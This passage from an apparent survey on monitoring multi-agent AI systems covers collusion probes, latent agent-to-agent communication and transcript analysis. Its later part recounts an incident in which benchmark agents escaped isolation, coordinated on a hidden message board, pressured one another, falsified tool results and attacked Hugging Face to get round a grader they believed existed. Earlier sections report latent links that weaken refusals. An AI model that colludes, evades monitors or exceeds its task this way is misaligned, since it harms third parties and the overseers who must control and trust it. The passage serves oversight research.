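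The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Sonnet 5 found open statements of coordination in only two of them, so a monitor that searched for such statements would miss nearly all of them. The probes transferred poorly. The best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than chance. Some of the agents may have just shown bad judgement, in which case there was no collusion to detect. In a second test, based on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. Only four agents shared a solution on the board, which is too few to support a conclusion.

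Text can still be a better source than activations. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested their own probe on published runs of collusion between agents that review each other's work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.50, while a simple classifier based on word counts had 0.89, because these agents had discussed the collusion openly.

### Instruction or decision?

In NARCBench, every colluder received an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused. They reused the committee scenarios with Qwen3-14B agents. A probe trained in the NARCBench way had an AUROC of 0.46 at separating colluders from refusers, which is no better than chance.

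Including refusers in the training data raised the AUROC to 1.00. But the refusers' prompts also contained a note that they had declined, and the probe was mostly detecting the instruction and the note. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context and recorded the activations again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Part of the fall may have occurred because the probe had never trained on this kind of input.

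The problem also affects methods that don't train on colluders. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) average the activations of agents known to behave normally and flag any agent whose activations differ too much from that average. The method very accurately detected agents with malicious prompts, false tool results or poisoned memories. When Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it, it flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers.

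The activations do contain some information about an agent's decision to collude or refuse. Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe to distinguish those that colluded from those that refused. This probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 on the original colluders and refusers after the instruction was gone. It was a weak alarm, catching at most 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and more training examples didn't help.

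An operator who writes all the prompts already knows what instructions they contain, so a probe is more useful if an attacker has hidden the instruction in a document, or if an agent has picked up the goal in training. To imitate the second case, the researchers fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies and others on honest replies, then gave both the same honest prompt. The probe trained on instructed colluders and refusers separated the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995, though it may have partly detected the colluders' writing style rather than a goal.

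The alarm threshold didn't carry over to these agents. At the setting meant to give 1% false alarms, the probe flagged every run with a hidden goal, but also 21% of the runs with agents fine-tuned on honest replies and 28% of those with the original model. The false-alarm rate rose even between two tasks with instructed colluders (committees and code review), from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. An operator should therefore reset the threshold using honest runs of the system the probe will monitor.

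The choice of training examples mattered more than the rule for combining scores. When the training data included refusers, taking the largest score caught 86% of attempts before the vote, and a likelihood-ratio test that allowed for any number of colluders caught 85%. When the researchers trained the probe only on colluders and honest agents, as in NARCBench, taking the largest score caught 6%.

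### From a flagged group to an explanation

A high score doesn't show what the agents are planning or how they coordinate. Some tests also identify the likely members of the group. One of Mohsin and Rahman's tests identified exactly the right agents, but mostly because it detected which agents had received the instruction.

The researchers also tested whether the probe's direction affects behaviour. Removing it from the colluders' activations as they wrote lowered their success rate from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction did not lower it. Adding it to the refusers' activations didn't make them collude. The direction therefore contributes to successful collusion but isn't enough to cause it. To find out how the agents coordinated, an investigator would still have to read their private messages, or change those messages and rerun the system.

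Most of these methods score each agent separately and combine only the results. Activation Alignment compares the activations themselves, which is straightforward only when the agents are copies of one model, because different models don't share a coordinate system. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) finds that the similarity of models' internal representations strongly predicts how their interactions turn out. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) combines signs of agreement in activations over many conversations, because single conversations vary too much. These signs tracked the agents' visible agreement but lagged behind it, so activations may not always give early warning.

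Reading several models together also requires access to all their activations. A company that runs its own open-weight models has this access, but a developer who uses a closed model through an online service does not. If the agents in a group come from several companies, each company would have to run a probe on its own model and share the scores.

### Agents that communicate by activations

Some agents now send one another activations instead of text. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes text as a bottleneck, because the sender has to turn its internal state into words and the receiver has to turn the words back into numbers. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender passes on activations from its last layer, and a small trained network adapts them for the receiver. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) points out that the transcript of such a system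 shows what the receiver did, but not the private message that influenced it.

The connection can also make a system less safe. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, connected pairs of small models from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained the link on harmless tasks and left the models' weights unchanged. Compared with text messages, the link reduced the number of tokens and raised accuracy on a maths test from 51.5% to 65.3%. But the average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 4.4 to 31.1 out of 100. The score also rose in a chain of three models and in a system where two models passed their work to a third.

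On harmful requests, the probability that the receiver's reply began with a refusal was 0.82 when it worked alone, 0.84 with text messages and 0.29 with the trained link. The receiver could still refuse, since forcing the first word of its reply to be "Sorry" lowered the harmful score from 31.1 to 1.6. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded the link for completing tasks but not for preserving refusals. Testing either model's safety by itself would miss this problem, because neither model had changed.

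Researchers can study these private messages with counterfactual tests. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) replaces the message with one the sender wrote for a different question, in the same format and about the same length. If the receiver's answer stays the same, the content of the message probably didn't matter, even if having a message improved the answer. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a similar test on models that write by gradually refining a whole text. It changes the message without changing the receiver's own draft.

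Researchers can also check what a message contains, at least in simple cases. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), one copy of Qwen3-4B sent private facts to another through its stored internal state. Changing one fact moved the probability of the receiver's target answer by 13.8 percentage points, so the facts affected its behaviour. An automated check detected 93.1% of messages in which a fact had changed, with false alarms on about 5% of the others. This task was much easier than working out what two agents are telling each other when nobody knows the subject, because the researchers wrote the facts themselves and trained the check on thousands of examples.

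## What do the records of a large agent system show?

Most agents still write to one another in ordinary text, which an investigator can read, but the amount of text makes this difficult. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analysed one agent's attempt at a machine-learning research project. The attempt produced almost 13 million tokens, roughly a hundred novels' worth, and 89% of them came from sub-agents to which the main agent had delegated work. A large test can produce thousands of *transcripts*, the records of an agent's messages, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Investigators therefore use language models to label the passages, then count the labels.

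### From transcripts to counts

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which several models were run on hacking exercises and one scored unexpectedly low. The researchers wanted to know whether the scores reflected the model's ability or a problem with the test. They removed incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts, and read a sample. Some agents had declined to take key steps, calling them too dangerous, or had stopped halfway. The researchers then narrowed their question to how many of the failures were refusals.

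A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers then built a *scanner*, an automatic method of detecting a pattern in transcripts. Their scanner prompted a language model to label each transcript as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal. In early trials the model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of labelling the transcript, so they made the instructions clearer.

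The researchers checked the scanner on 400 samples that one of them had labelled by hand. For whether a refusal had occurred, its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found, was 0.998 out of 1. They also found agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so they widened "indirect refusal" to include them. They tested the revised scanner against the same labels, which may overstate its accuracy on new transcripts. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. For more subjective qualities, such as harmfulness, the guide recommends several human raters, ideally people who haven't seen the scanner's labels and don't know what result the researchers expect.

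A scanner that is usually right can still give a misleading count. Let *p* be the true share of transcripts that contain a behaviour, *s* the share of those that the scanner flags, and *f* the share of the other transcripts that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{share flagged}=ps+(1-p)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{\text{share flagged}-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain a threat, and a scanner catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 160 + 490 = 650 transcripts, or 6.5%, although only 2% contain a threat. The formula recovers the 2% only if someone has estimated *s* and *f* by reading unflagged transcripts as well as flagged ones. Investigators often begin with unusual transcripts, such as those of tasks completed in suspiciously few steps, so to estimate how common a behaviour is, they need a random sample or a correction for how they chose the transcripts.

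Pilditch and colleagues warn that an analyst's findings can depend on which model and categories they choose and whether they label single actions or whole runs, even when each choice is defensible. Comparing labels from several models shows how stable the labels are, but the models may all make the same mistake. Pilditch and colleagues therefore link every label to its source and place the labels on a timeline beside recorded events and token use. In the research project, the timeline showed mostly operational work and manuscript writing, with little sustained effort to generate hypotheses. The labels for sub-agents are based on the main agent's instructions, so they may not match what the sub-agents did.

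### Where the categories come from

A researcher can take the categories from the transcripts themselves or use an existing list. Grounded theory, a method from the social sciences that dates from 1967, takes them from the data. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, have language models carry it out:

1. A model reads each transcript and attaches short labels to what the agent does, with a quotation as evidence for each.
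2. The model groups the labels from a batch of transcripts into categories.
3. A manager, also a language model, compares these with the categories from earlier batches and decides which to add, merge, split or flag.
4. When the number of new categories stays below a set limit for two batches in a row, the process stops, and a model writes an overall account of the behaviour.

Social scientists call this stopping point *saturation*. Here it is weaker evidence that the categories are complete than the term suggests, because the manager merges new categories into old ones whenever it can, which by itself reduces the number of additions. The process may also stop before it reaches a behaviour that occurs in one transcript in a thousand.

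On three sets of transcripts that experts had already studied, the method found 74% to 91% of the experts' failure types. It also found types they had missed, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and then not carrying it out. Its coverage of the experts' explanations of individual failures varied more, from 58% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, to 88% on a simulated shop. A language model judged whether the method's findings matched the experts'.

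The categories can also separate similar-looking behaviours. In web-browsing tasks, clicking on a visible control was associated with success, but clicking and then declaring the task finished without checking was associated with failure. The grounded-theory categories predicted failure better than categories from a much simpler method on software tasks, but worse on customer-service tasks. Both results held for all four models tested. In the simpler method, a model listed behaviours after seeing a few examples. The tests covered only single agents, and Lu and colleagues recommend treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

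Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, offer a fixed list instead. Six researchers built it from 565 descriptions of agents in published papers. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning and evaluating, which divide into 46 narrower ones and 120 specific behaviours. The researchers measured agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

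Here $p_o$ is how often two coders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Two people scored 0.87 against each other on the broad actions and 0.72 on the narrower ones, and a language model scored 0.74 and 0.71 against one of them. However, they coded 20 sentences from research papers, which are much tidier than transcripts.

A fixed list of labels makes systems comparable. In samples of 100 transcripts each, carrying out actions made up 29.5% of the labels for SWE-agent, which repairs software, and 17.3% for HyperAgent, a group of agents for similar work. Finer labels can suggest why a run failed. In one failed repair, SWE-agent wrote that it should test its change, concluded that it couldn't, and submitted it anyway. Gao and colleagues then found this pattern in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third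 of the time.

Fixed lists are better for comparing versions of a system because the categories stay the same. Grounded theory suits unfamiliar behaviour, since a list built from published papers may have no category for it. Gao and colleagues partly address this by letting their software propose new entries.

### Two readings of the same training runs

Researchers can also use SAE features to look for patterns in these records, as they do when comparing datasets. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied SAEs and language-model summaries to 114 GB of records from training models to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate before they move. SAE features revealed fine-grained habits, such as role-playing and switching languages, while the summaries were better at describing the models' strategies and bugs in the game software.

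In automated tests, 90% of the patterns built from groups of SAE features were statistically significant. In two user studies, however, many of the findings didn't help people, and some SAE features that seemed interesting and useful may have made their judgements worse. A subset of the findings did help with prediction. When the researchers added findings to an untrained agent's instructions, its score rose by 14.2%. This shows that the findings contained usable advice about the game, but not that the trained models had improved for the same reasons.

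### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a much larger group of agents. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how agents in a cybersecurity test came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

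In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but on 8 July one that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July.

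The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people, and to rate each passage it found from 1 to 5 for importance. Other copies of the model then read the top-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote reports. The investigators also read selected passages themselves.

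One search for agents that had tried to warn a human returned ten results. Only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents went on to raise the alarm. Many agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. The transcripts are a good source on what those agents did, but they can't show how those agents differed from the tens of thousands that never found the board.

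### Why the agents joined

To study motives, the investigators took 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. A model tagged every reason it found in their transcripts:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the software that would score them | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
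| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labelled about 60 agents as trying to understand the scoring and about 30 as looking for solutions or earlier attempts. These counts are the basis for the conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scoring software, rather than steal answers.

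The conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully, and they consider the two leading motives hard to tell apart. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out its actual motive. A counterfactual test could have helped, such as giving new copies of the model the same messages and a task they could solve. But about 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't run because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

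### Reading transcripts and messages together

The messages were terse and full of private abbreviations. The investigators could see what each one meant and what it led to by tracing it to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. They found that one agent had sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

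The combined records also showed how agents came to put the group ahead of their own tasks. Some experiments would help the group but probably make the agent that ran them fail its task. One agent agreed to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. Another agent sent it a message urging it to keep its promise, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the first agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the group and decided to go ahead. Investigators needed the transcript as well as the message to see that the agent had given in to the pressure. They aren't certain that it then ran the experiment.

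A transcript can also be wrong about the group. The agent that started the board concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same moment, but most had probably found its messages. A restart wiped part of another agent's memory and transcript, and that agent was puzzled by messages still on the board that it didn't remember writing.

The two sources together still left out an important part of the explanation. Early on, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Much of what they did afterwards, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this grader. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. The investigators could learn this only by finding out how OpenAI had set up the test.

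### Gaps and errors in the evidence

On their first two visits, the investigators relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their authors, but found only three in this set. OpenAI later estimated that the set covered about 30% of the activity, and supplied a much larger one for the third visit. The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the larger set, and concluded that these agents produced well over 95% of the messages. If the true share were only 95%, at least 99 messages in a sample of 100 would be traceable about 4% of the time, so the conclusion is reasonable, but "well over" is slightly generous.

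Most of the transcripts still lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because of restarts. At least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, also contained tool results that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

The models that analysed the records also introduced errors. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour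 sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol made this problem worse, because about 5% of the agents involved were copies of it. METR noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have caught one. Agreement between two copies would be little reassurance, since they may share the same bias. A better check would be to have people and another company's model label the same random sample. The investigators measured the error in their reconstructed timestamps, which was typically about 12 seconds where they could test it, but they give no comparable accuracy figure for their labels of behaviour.

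They don't think they could have read this much material in six days without the models, though they expect that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the models' mistakes.

### How independent was the investigation?

The argument against calling the investigation independent is that OpenAI controlled the evidence. OpenAI supplied the records, limited the scope to 26 June through 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed no more than thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. The investigators also acknowledge that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

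In their defence, they state that they stand by their findings and that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report. OpenAI also gave them more data when they pointed out gaps, and tracing messages let them test whether the data were complete. The tracing could not show whether anyone had altered a transcript. For that they relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign to the contrary.

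The restricted scope is a more serious limit on what the investigation can explain. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could examine neither. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The investigators could not test this because the training was also out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. OpenAI and METR published their accounts of the incident on the same day, and METR's team had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.
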